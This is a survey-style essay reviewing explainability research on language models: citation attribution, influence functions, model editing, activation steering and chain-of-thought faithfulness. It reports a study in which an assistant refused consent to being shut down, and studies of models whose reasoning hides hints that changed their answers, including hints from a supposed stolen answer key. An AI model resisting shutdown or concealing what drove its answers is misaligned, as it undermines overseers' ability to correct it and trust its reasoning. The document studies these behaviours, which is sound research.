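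A simple text comparison can detect unsupported statements about as well as a model's attention scores. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) looks for such statements in clinical summaries by measuring how much the model attended to the source as it wrote. This gave an AUC of 76.7 for a medical model. Using a small off-the-shelf model to compare the meaning of each piece of the summary with the pieces of the source gave 76.4. With Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, only one of six ways of combining the attention scores did meaningfully better than chance. The attention scores require no extra computation if a system already computes them for citations, but the comparison also works on closed models.

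### Did the passage cause the answer?

When a system retrieves documents, developers can score whole passages instead of words, which researchers call context attribution. The term can refer to finding passages that support the answer (corroboration) or passages that affected what the model wrote (contribution). A citation is correct but unfaithful if it points to a passage that supports the answer but did not affect what the model wrote.

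The difference matters most to an organisation whose chatbot is meant to answer from its own documents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot described a nonexistent refund rule for bereavement fares. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, suggest that the airline would have benefited from knowing whether the answer came from its policy. But the airline could also have found the error by comparing the answer with the policy, without knowing the cause.

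A model's citation is poor evidence of what caused its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied activations from one run into the other. For a question about the capital of Uganda, copying the activations at the word "Uganda" was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most influential. The model seems to cite partly by matching a name in the document to a name in the question, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. The evidence covers one small model and simple factual questions.

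Experiments on citations also need a control. In one version of their planted-word test, Khan and Bhuyan added words to a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence, then checked whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. It did in 79 to 90 percent of cases, but the rate was 100 percent with nothing planted, because they had chosen passages that the model already cited. The high figure came from how they selected the cases, as in the survey's hallucination study, so it does not show that the model cites carelessly.

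A more direct approach is to remove passages and see whether the answer changes. ContextCite, a method from 2024, does this for random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula to the results:

log-odds of the answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if passage *i* is present and 0 if it is not, and the weight *w*ᵢ becomes the passage's score. The method also pushes most weights to zero, because usually only a few passages matter. Other methods save computation by reusing parts of earlier runs or by using a smaller model as a stand-in. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to estimate the effect of removing each passage with a mathematical guarantee.

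The scores are harder to interpret when an agent works over many steps, because the final answer may depend on an earlier message that in turn depended on a document. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces the answer to its immediate sources, then repeats the process for those sources. With ContextCite as the scoring method and Qwen2.5-7B as the model, this raised the share of true sources found from 41.6 to 85.7 percent. It was still much worse at finding the exact stretch of text, with an F1 of 40.3.

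Removal has a more basic limitation because deleting a passage does not delete what the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page for an old version of the programming library pandas. The page correctly supports the model's answer about a command, but the model had already learned the command in training, so removing the page changes little and the page gets a low score. A system that drops low-scoring passages would discard the evidence a reader needs.

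To test this, they further trained three open models on one set of cybersecurity texts, which let them know what each model had learned. They then gave the models questions with six passages each, three from those texts and three from texts not used in that training. They used four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to identify which passages overlapped with the model's knowledge. The best method was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The methods also ranked the passages quite differently before and after the extra training.

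This depends partly on what the scores should mean. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly shows that the passage didn't cause the answer, but not that it was irrelevant. The methods also had no built-in way to label passages as known or new, so Trinh and colleagues had to add a rule for that, and a better rule might improve the results. But a developer looking at a low score still can't tell whether the passage is useless or the model could answer without it. Running the question once with no passages would help, since a model that gives the same answer probably had it from training.

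Brink and colleagues instead trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory. To make training examples, they kept a fact in the text if the model had failed to recall it and removed it if the model could recall it. On two outside sets of questions, the probes were 92 to 99 percent accurate. This was an easy test, because one set always came with a relevant passage and the other never did, so a program that merely checked for a passage would have scored 100 percent. A stricter test paired facts that the model knew with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92 percent of those answers to memory. That fell to about 72 percent when the irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer.

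The study also tests the assumption behind this approach, that using the right source makes an answer more likely to be right, and finds that it holds to a degree. When the model needed its own knowledge but relied on an irrelevant passage, the risk of error rose by up to about 70 percent. When it needed the passage but relied on memory, the risk rose by about 30 percent. Many answers from the right source were still wrong, since a model can use a passage and still misunderstand it. A system could use a probe like this to choose which answers to check again, but the probe alone could not establish that an answer is right.

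### Tests with a known cause

Most evaluations of attribution remove the text with the highest scores and measure how far the answer's probability falls, which favours methods that compute their scores by removal. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) avoid this circularity by using cases where the cause of the answer is known. They gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned, such as one claiming that Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters in Ankara. The answer shows whether the model used the passage ("Ankara") or its memory ("Newport"). Other cases had an irrelevant passage or two competing ones.

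They compared removal, integrated gradients, attention weights and a new method, MechLight, on five models with up to seven billion weights. MechLight finds the attention component that does most to favour the model's answer over its main alternative, then highlights the words this component attends to.

One test measured how much the five highest scores reduced uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. When the two conflicted, removal typically reduced this uncertainty by about 20 percent and MechLight by about 17 percent. Integrated gradients and attention weights each reduced it by about 9 percent. With two competing passages, MechLight's scores removed about a quarter of the uncertainty about which one the model had used.

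Integrated gradients did much better at locating the answer within the passage, coming second to MechLight. A heat map can therefore highlight the word the model copied and still be of little use for telling copied answers from remembered ones. The poor results of integrated gradients and attention weights surprised Sun and colleagues, because both methods do well on conventional faithfulness tests.

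All four methods got worse with longer passages, and all were biased by position. Removal and integrated gradients tended to favour the later of two passages, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, even after the researchers swapped the passages. A highlight on the second passage may therefore reflect the method's position bias rather than the passage's influence on the answer. In a sample of failures, the highlights often fell on words like "the", on names next to the answer, or on the question.

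These tests use short answers and fairly small models, and MechLight must be given the competing answers in advance, which a user with an open question usually doesn't have. Nobody would need a heat map for the test cases either, since anyone who reads the passage can see that "Ankara" came from it. It is harder to tell where an answer came from when the passage agrees with the answer the model would have given without it, and Sun and colleagues say there is no reliable standard for testing that yet.

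Attribution looks more useful when someone already knows that an answer is wrong. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied failures of small open models on four widely used benchmarks. For each failure, they found the first wrong token and a replacement that would have corrected the answer, then scored how much each part of the input favoured the wrong token over the replacement. In one case, a prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the model wrote a comma. The heat map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had hardly counted against writing one, whereas in a larger model from the same family it clearly had.

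For instruction-following, coding and agent tasks, the heat map alone revealed a pattern like this in most of the failures analysed. Tracing the scores through the model's layers still left many mathematical errors unexplained. Hiding about two of the highest-scoring tokens was usually enough to turn the model away from its error, so these tokens suggest where a developer might reword a prompt.

However, Tan and colleagues could analyse only 17 to 41 percent of the failures on each benchmark, roughly 200 of 926 in total. The rest lacked a clear pair of tokens where one substitution would have corrected the answer. The researchers also did not test whether developers with these maps fix prompts faster than developers who try a few rewordings. And the method requires the correct token, which a developer reviewing benchmark failures can work out but a user deciding whether to believe an answer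 does not have.

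## Can developers use explanations to repair a model or its training data?

A developer who knows that an answer is wrong can look for the cause in the training data or inside the model. The fix should also correct the error in answers to related questions, leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, and be better than one the developer could get from a keyword search, a new prompt or ordinary further training.

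### Estimating what a training example did

To learn whether a training example caused an error, a developer could remove it, train the model again and see what changed, but that takes a whole training run for each example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining:

influence of *z* on *t* = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

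Here *z* is a training example, *t* is a test case and *L* is the loss. The gradient ∇*L* describes how the loss changes as each model weight changes. **H**, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves as the model weights move in any direction. The result, called the influence of *z* on *t*, is the rate at which the loss on *t* changes as *z* gets more weight in training. The example helps if this value is negative, because more weight on *z* would reduce the loss, and does harm if it is positive. Removing one of *n* examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/*n*, so the predicted change in the loss on *t* is −1/*n* times the influence.

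The sign is easy to get wrong. The survey by Wu and colleagues describes this formula as the effect of removing an example, but its sign is the one for adding weight to the example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means the example supports the model's prediction. A developer who confuses the two conventions could delete helpful examples instead of harmful ones.

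Suppose a model consists of a single number θ, fitted to the values 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − *z*)². The best fit is the mean, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so extra weight on the 6 moves θ at a rate of 3. Removing the 6 takes away a weight of 1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will move by −1/3 × 3 = −1, from 3 to 2. Refitting to 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The predicted change has the right direction but is too small, because the formula extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in weight to the removal of a third of the data. For a test value of 2, it predicts that the loss will fall from 0.5 to −0.5, which is impossible for a squared error. The true new loss is 0.125. With 1,000 values, the estimated change in θ would be off by only about 0.1 percent.

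Language models have plenty of data, but their Hessians are too large to store or invert. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoided storing the Hessian by using an iterative procedure, but this can need thousands of steps, each taking about as much computation as a gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights, using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

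EK-FAC assumes that the model's layers do not interact, so each layer gets its own, much smaller matrix. It also assumes that, within a layer, the incoming activations are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's output, so it can build the layer's matrix from two small ones. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its full matrix would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. The two small matrices have 16 million and 100 million entries. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each of the main directions these matrices define. It also adds a small constant, called damping, so that directions in which the loss is nearly flat do not produce enormous scores. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the feed-forward layers, not the attention layers.

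Neither independence assumption is strictly true. A more basic problem is that the original theory assumes training has found a single best set of weights. Developers stop training a language model before that point, and many different sets of weights would do about equally well. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks. Their scores approximate a small adjustment to the finished model that keeps its weights and outputs close to what they were. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence of what a new training run would produce, which is what a developer planning a repair wants to know.

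### Finding the right documents

Wu and colleagues tested EK-FAC on four models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, after further training them on 5,183 scientific abstracts from the SciFact collection. They gave each model the first three sentences of an abstract, let it write a continuation, and used EK-FAC to rank 100 candidate abstracts by their estimated influence on that continuation. The abstract that the sentences came from was among the candidates. It ranked in the top five in 64 percent of cases for two of the models, and in 78 and 81 percent for the others. Five random picks from 100 would include the right abstract 5 percent of the time, although the survey gives the chance rate as 1 percent.

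The method clearly beats chance, but the search was easy because the model's input contained three sentences copied from the target abstract. An ordinary text search would have found the abstract almost every time, and the survey did not compare the two. The test also included no error to repair, so it shows that the scores can recover a source document, but not that removing or correcting a document fixes anything. The method is also slow at scale. For the largest model, scoring 100 candidates took about three minutes on eight high-end processors, so scoring a million would take about three weeks. Grosse and colleagues reduced this kind of computation by first filtering candidates with a keyword method and by sharing the work among many questions.

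Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on documents stating invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so the model could have learned the answers only from those documents. EK-FAC found 70 percent of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but 45 percent when 50 differently worded documents did. TRAK, another gradient-based method, fell from about 90 percent to below 10 percent between the same two conditions. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a standard keyword search formula, did well throughout.

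Yu and colleagues traced the failures to the way the methods combine scores. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole text hides their contribution. The usual loss shrinks that contribution further when the model has learned the fact well. For a token to which the model gives probability *p*, the usual gradient equals (1 − *p*) times the gradient of an alternative loss called negative log-odds. If *p* is 0.99, the token contributes a hundredth of what it would under negative log-odds. Yu and colleagues switched to this alternative loss and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The share of correct documents found then rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one setting, the simplest gradient method went from 1 percent to 100 percent.

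Keyword search did well partly because the test used invented functions, whose unique names appear in both the question and the documents. A company's name is similarly easy to search for, so a developer looking for the source of a wrong fact about a named company should probably start with a text search. Tracing is more useful when the cause shares few words with the output. Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which an AI assistant refused consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts merely shared phrases such as "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, they included a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew, and a story about a man close to death in the desert, which no obvious keyword search would have found.

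These traces suggest that the assistant was imitating stories, but the scores came from the pretrained model, not the fine-tuned assistant that gave the answer. The researchers could also search only a fraction of the training texts. Influence was spread over many texts, so deleting a few of them would probably not have removed the behaviour.

### From tracing to a repair

Much recent work improves methods for tracing outputs to training data. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model briefly towards an output and away from it, then check which training texts it now predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods on influence metrics. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses gradients of the activations, because one example's effect is spread so thinly over billions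 of weights that it is hard to detect there. Its stated aims include removing contaminated data. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) provides a known fault to trace, a Llama 3.1 8B model that gave sharply more false answers after being trained on false facts. If a method found the planted examples, a developer would know which data to delete.

Some studies have gone on to change the data. Orgad and colleagues report that Koh and Liang used influence functions to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy, and that a 2025 robotics study by Agia and colleagues identified harmful demonstrations and achieved the best results to date with only 33 percent of the original training data. Neither study involved a large language model.

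The clearest repair of a language model is in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), where Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to reduce toxic output. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that simply removing the training documents to which Coalson's team traced the toxicity failed. In a model with 160 million weights, dropping the most influential 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

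The document scores did not distinguish toxic passages from common function words or odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson's team therefore subtracted the influence on non-toxic outputs and looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens. They kept the documents but penalised the model during training for learning those tokens, about 2 percent of the total. The table gives results for one model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and LAMBADA tests how well it predicts a passage's last word.

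| Training | Toxicity score | Chance of toxic output | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.557 | 56.0% | 25.84 | 45.0% |
| Word filtering | 0.413 | 39.0% | 25.63 | 43.3% |
| IF-GUIDE | 0.101 | 5.4% | 26.77 | 43.3% |

This is good evidence that an explanation can guide a repair. Toxicity fell far more than with word filtering, though fluency dropped slightly. The tokens chosen with the 160-million-weight model also worked for models of up to a billion weights, so a developer might be able to do the tracing, which takes a lot of compute, on a small model. But even the largest of these models is tiny by the standards of late 2026.

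Matlin and colleagues point out that the larger models trained on the same texts with the same tokens marked, so nobody knows whether the result holds for new text. They add that a classifier that flags toxic tokens with little computation might do as well, especially if the comparison counts the computation spent on tracing. They want the methods compared at equal total computation, and say their own case for using attribution in pretraining would fail if attribution did worse.

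They also warn against assuming that data which influenced a model in the past will be useful in future training. A model may have learned to add from simple sums, but once it can add, it gains little from more of them. Material that contributed nothing early in training may become useful once the model has learned the basics. Past influence can suggest what to test, but the developer still has to train with the changed data and measure the result.

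### Adding examples and rationales

Explanations can also show developers what to add to the training data. A model often learns a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose most training reviews that mention a certain director are positive. The model may learn to call any review with that name positive. If it mislabels a negative review and a heat map shows high scores on the director's name, the developer can add counterexamples so that the name no longer predicts the label. These could be negative reviews that mention the director, or copies of existing reviews with the name swapped and the label unchanged.

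To check the repair, the developer can swap names in reviews the model has not seen and count how often its prediction changes. Counting which words occur with which labels might have revealed the same pattern without an explanation method, but it would list every such pattern in the data, while the explanation suggests which ones the model uses. Wu and colleagues describe a related method for social bias. In 2023, Thakur and colleagues used a pretrained model to find the most biased training examples, modified them, and trained the model further on them. The method needs only a few examples, though a bias that appears in many forms may require more.

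Another strategy in the survey uses explanations written by a large model as training data for a small one. In a common version, the large model writes an answer and a rationale (its stated reasons) for each question, and the small model learns to produce both:

total loss = loss on the answer + λ × loss on the rationale

The number λ sets how much the rationale counts. If the question is whether a shop owes a refund, the answer is just "no", while the rationale might say that the customer returned the item after 40 days and the limit is 30. The rationale gives the small model more evidence about the rule than the one-word answer does. If the model learns to produce the answer and the rationale as separate tasks, it can skip the rationale when in use, so training on rationales need not slow it down.

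These rationales need to be correct and useful for learning, but they don't have to be faithful. A clear account of the refund rule could teach the small model well even if the large model reached its answer in some other way. Developers can remove some bad rationales by discarding those that lead to a wrong answer, but others will get through because a flawed argument can end in the right answer. A fair test compares the small model with the same model trained only on the large model's answers, using extra questions to make up for the cost of writing the rationales.

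### Editing and pruning components

A developer can find and change the component behind a behaviour instead of changing the data. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on this approach and divides it into locating a component and acting on it. Researchers may locate a component by training a probe, measuring gradients, or blocking the component and watching the output. Blocking gives more direct evidence than probing, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. The developer can then weaken or strengthen the component, retrain only its weights, or add a vector to the activations. The survey groups the uses into improving alignment, capability and efficiency.

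Editing a fact is the most precise of these repairs. Suppose a developer has found a layer that receives the vector **k** when the model reads "the club's manager is" and multiplies it by the weight matrix **W**. The output **Wk** leads to the old manager's name, and the developer wants the output **u**, which leads to the new one. The simplest edit is:

**W′** = **W** + (**u** − **Wk**) **k**ᵀ / (**k**ᵀ**k**)

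The new matrix gives exactly **u** for the input **k**, and the same output as before for an input at right angles to **k**. But if the input for another fact overlaps with **k** by 20 percent, its output shifts by 20 percent of the correction, whether or not that fact was wrong. Practical methods add constraints to protect other facts, but this overlap helps explain why edits can interfere with each other.

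*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes three measures that researchers usually use to score an edit. Success means the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, generality means it still gives that answer when the prompt is reworded, and locality means its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. A model edited to name a club's new manager might pass all three tests by producing that name whenever it sees similar words, and then give the same name when someone asks who managed the club before. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), which examines nine recent methods, argues that the field's reported success is illusory.

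Repeated edits can also degrade a model. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared a single edit with series of 50, 100 and 200 on a medical model that handles images and text. Performance generally fell as the number of edits grew. One method became worse at preserving other answers, while another preserved them more consistently but still lost some of the corrections. A developer with one urgent error to fix might accept that risk, but a hospital that updates hundreds of facts a year would do better to supply current facts in retrieved documents, which it can change without editing the model.

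Ordinary fine-tuning may also edit models better than earlier comparisons suggested. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that those comparisons had trained the model on each edit until it was fully learned before moving to the next, which made the edits interfere. Going through all the edits repeatedly in small batches, as in normal training, worked much better. They also found that earlier editing methods had not picked the best parts of the model to train. With better-chosen parts, fine-tuning became one of the leading editing methods. Changing only part of the model still helped, but developers do not necessarily need to know where the model stores a fact.

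Pruning removes components instead of correcting them, often to save computation. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dalvi and colleagues that used an analysis of redundant neurons to make a model run about 1.4 times faster. Other researchers prune to remove unwanted behaviour, for example by removing attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. In 2023, Ma and colleagues linked 15 to 30 percent of the attention heads in six models to stereotypes, and reduced bias by removing the heads that contributed most. Removing a head also removes any other function it serves. Orgad and colleagues see great promise in such "surgical" repairs but consider them not yet fully practical.

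### Steering against prompting

Steering leaves the weights alone. One simple method, difference-in-means, collects activations from texts that contain a concept and from texts that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

**w** = mean(**h** with the concept) − mean(**h** without it)

As the model generates text, the developer adds α**w** to each activation vector **h**, where α sets the strength. With a sparse autoencoder, the developer instead picks a feature whose label matches the concept and increases its activation.

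In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with what a developer would otherwise use. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features for each of two layers in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its responses to ordinary instructions. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. Methods that needed training data got 144 examples per concept. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

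A language model then gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, measured by AUC. The table gives averages over both layers of both models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. LoReFT trains small changes to the activations. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

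| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 92.9 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 93.8 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 94.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 69.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 91.7 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 94.0 |
| Word counts | not tested | 91.4 |

Prompting was clearly the best steering method, and its lead was greater on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at best. Choosing sparse autoencoder features with labelled data raised their detection AUC from 69.5 to 91.7 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering, so a component that reliably indicates a concept is not necessarily the one to change. In detection, a classifier that only counted words came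 within three points of the best method.

The comparison favors prompting in one respect, because developers train these models to follow instructions, and including a topic is an easy one. The sparse autoencoders also depended on automatically generated labels, many of which described single words. Later studies have shown that this dependence matters. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) kept only features that scored well on a test of their effect on the output. With those features, sparse autoencoders outperformed every other activation-based method in the comparison on one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and reached 90.7 percent of the best method's score on another.

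Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further by labelling features with the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts and choosing a separate strength for each feature. Their results came close to AxBench's scores for LoRA, about 0.6 on Gemma-2-9B, but stayed below prompting. They tested only the best matches between features and labels, up to 50 per forum, so a developer who needs to control one particular behaviour may not find a good feature for it. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

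The prompting result has held up. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B and got a score of 1.079 for prompting, compared with AxBench's 1.075. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two models, and also measured side effects on language quality, other abilities and safety. Some steering methods beat prompting on existing benchmarks, but none had a stronger effect than prompting on the target behaviour without more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the target behaviour and the side effects.

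The side effects of steering a model's activations can be large and hard to predict. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that one method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 points. The method changes activations that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. In this model, activations from neutral text also fell on that side, so the method altered harmless answers. The same method did little damage when the researchers used it to make the model more compassionate.

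*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The effects were often asymmetric. For example, strengthening behaviour A could increase B, while strengthening B reduced A. The similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it does not reveal this asymmetry, and it explained at most 23 percent of the side effects. The study's forecasting method can rank likely side effects before a developer applies the steering, which would at least help them decide which behaviours to test first.

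Steering still has advantages that these averages do not measure. A developer can adjust its strength continuously, which is hard to do with a written instruction, and a user cannot disable it by asking the model to ignore its prompt. These advantages could justify the extra work when prompting fails to control a behaviour. For most other repairs, a developer has good reason to try a new prompt first, then fine-tuning.

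## Can a model's written reasoning be trusted as an explanation?

Developers often ask a model to reason step by step because this tends to make its answers more accurate. The steps also look like an explanation, so users might rely on them to decide whether to accept an answer, and companies might scan them for signs of misbehaviour.

Readers can easily confuse a chain of thought with a justification written after the answer. Such a justification cannot have affected the answer, but it may still describe the cause correctly. Some products hide the chain of thought and show only a summary of it, which is a third kind of text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why developers withhold the original: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer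 leaves out. But a summary can misdescribe faithful reasoning, and a user who sees only the summary cannot tell when it does.

### Why writing steps helps

A model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. One question in the survey by Wu and colleagues asks for the capital of the country where Plainfield Town Hall is located. Without written steps, the model has to work out both the country and its capital in the same pass. If it first writes that the town hall is in the United States, later passes can use that text and only have to find the capital. Written steps can therefore improve the answer even if they leave a lot out.

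These notes don't record how the model got from "Plainfield Town Hall" to "United States", a step that happened in its activations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) compares written reasoning to lossy compression, because the writing reduces computation spread across a whole network to a single line of text. Davies and Bearman describe a more serious possibility, that the model needs the extra passes it gets from writing the text to reach its answer, but the words don't reflect what those passes compute.

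OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, gives an extreme example of written reasoning that doesn't explain the answer. Researchers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to reason about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then answered correctly. Recalling one fact probably needs no written steps, so this example is weak evidence about harder problems.

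### The survey's false-step test

Wu and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their reasoning. They used 3,000 questions that take two, three or four steps, such as who is head of state of the country where the actress Ellie Kemper is a citizen. Each model first answered with its own reasoning. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with a false version, which made Kemper a citizen of Croatia and named Croatia's president, and asked for the answer again. Their measure, fidelity, is the share of correct answers lost:

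fidelity = (accuracy with normal reasoning − accuracy with false reasoning) / accuracy with normal reasoning

On two-step questions, the accuracy of Mistral-v0.2, a model with seven billion weights, fell from 56.3 to 47.9 percent. Dividing this drop of 8.4 points by the original 56.3 gives a fidelity of about 15 percent. The older GPT-J had a fidelity of 86 percent. The table also shows each model's accuracy when it wrote no steps, which the survey reports separately.

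| Model | No steps | Normal reasoning | False reasoning | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23.1% | 51.9% | 7.3% | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 36.7% | 58.7% | 17.0% | 71% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 49.0% | 69.3% | 24.0% | 65% |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 44.0% | 56.3% | 47.9% | 15% |

The test is flawed because it gives a low score to a model that detects a false step and rejects it. Wu and colleagues observed that the newer models usually relied on their own reasoning instead of the false reasoning. In that case the answer did come from reasoning, but the test counts it as evidence of unfaithfulness. Mistral-v0.2 even did slightly better with false reasoning than with none.

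A high score is ambiguous too. The false text names the wrong head of state just before the model has to answer, so GPT-J could score well by copying the last name it read. Copying would show that the text can influence the answer, but not that GPT-J's own reasoning fully explains how it normally answers. The formula also counts any wrong answer as a sign of faithfulness, even one that doesn't follow from the false steps.

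The evidence doesn't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models' reasoning is generally faithful. They accept that a low score doesn't prove unfaithfulness, and a high score may come from copying, so the test can't settle the question either way. It does show that text placed before the answer strongly affected most of these small models. A better test would look at what the model writes after the false step, because a model that gives the right answer has explained itself only if it first writes something like "Kemper is American, not Croatian."

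Later work suggests that the flaw matters more as models improve. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models. Wrong calculations reduced the small models' accuracy by 50 to 60 percent but affected larger models much less. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, mostly withstand such changes. Under the survey's formula, these models would score as less faithful simply because they recover better from errors.

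### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers also test written reasoning by planting a cue in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used cues such as a pattern in the positions of the example answers, or an answer attributed to an expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these cues systematically changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' chains of thought did not mention them.

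In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models. It added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so even detailed reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer.

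Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Every hint suggested a wrong answer. One claimed that a Stanford professor favoured it, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. A hint counted as influential if the model chose the suggested answer only when given the hint, which happened in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

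Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4 percent of cases when it was a stolen answer key, 53.9 percent when it came from a professor and only 35.5 percent when it was their own supposed earlier answer. The reasoning may therefore be more useful to an overseer looking for cheating than to a user who wonders whether the model is just agreeing with them.

These rates do not show that models became more open between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 percent in Young's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were different, and the model may have been updated in between. The judging method alone can change the rate considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to Young's 10,276 cases. Searching for telltale phrases gave a rate of 74.4 percent, and adding a panel of three language models for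 the unclear cases raised it to 82.6 percent. The third method, which used Claude as the judge, gave a lower rate because it required the reasoning to depend on the hint, not just mention it.

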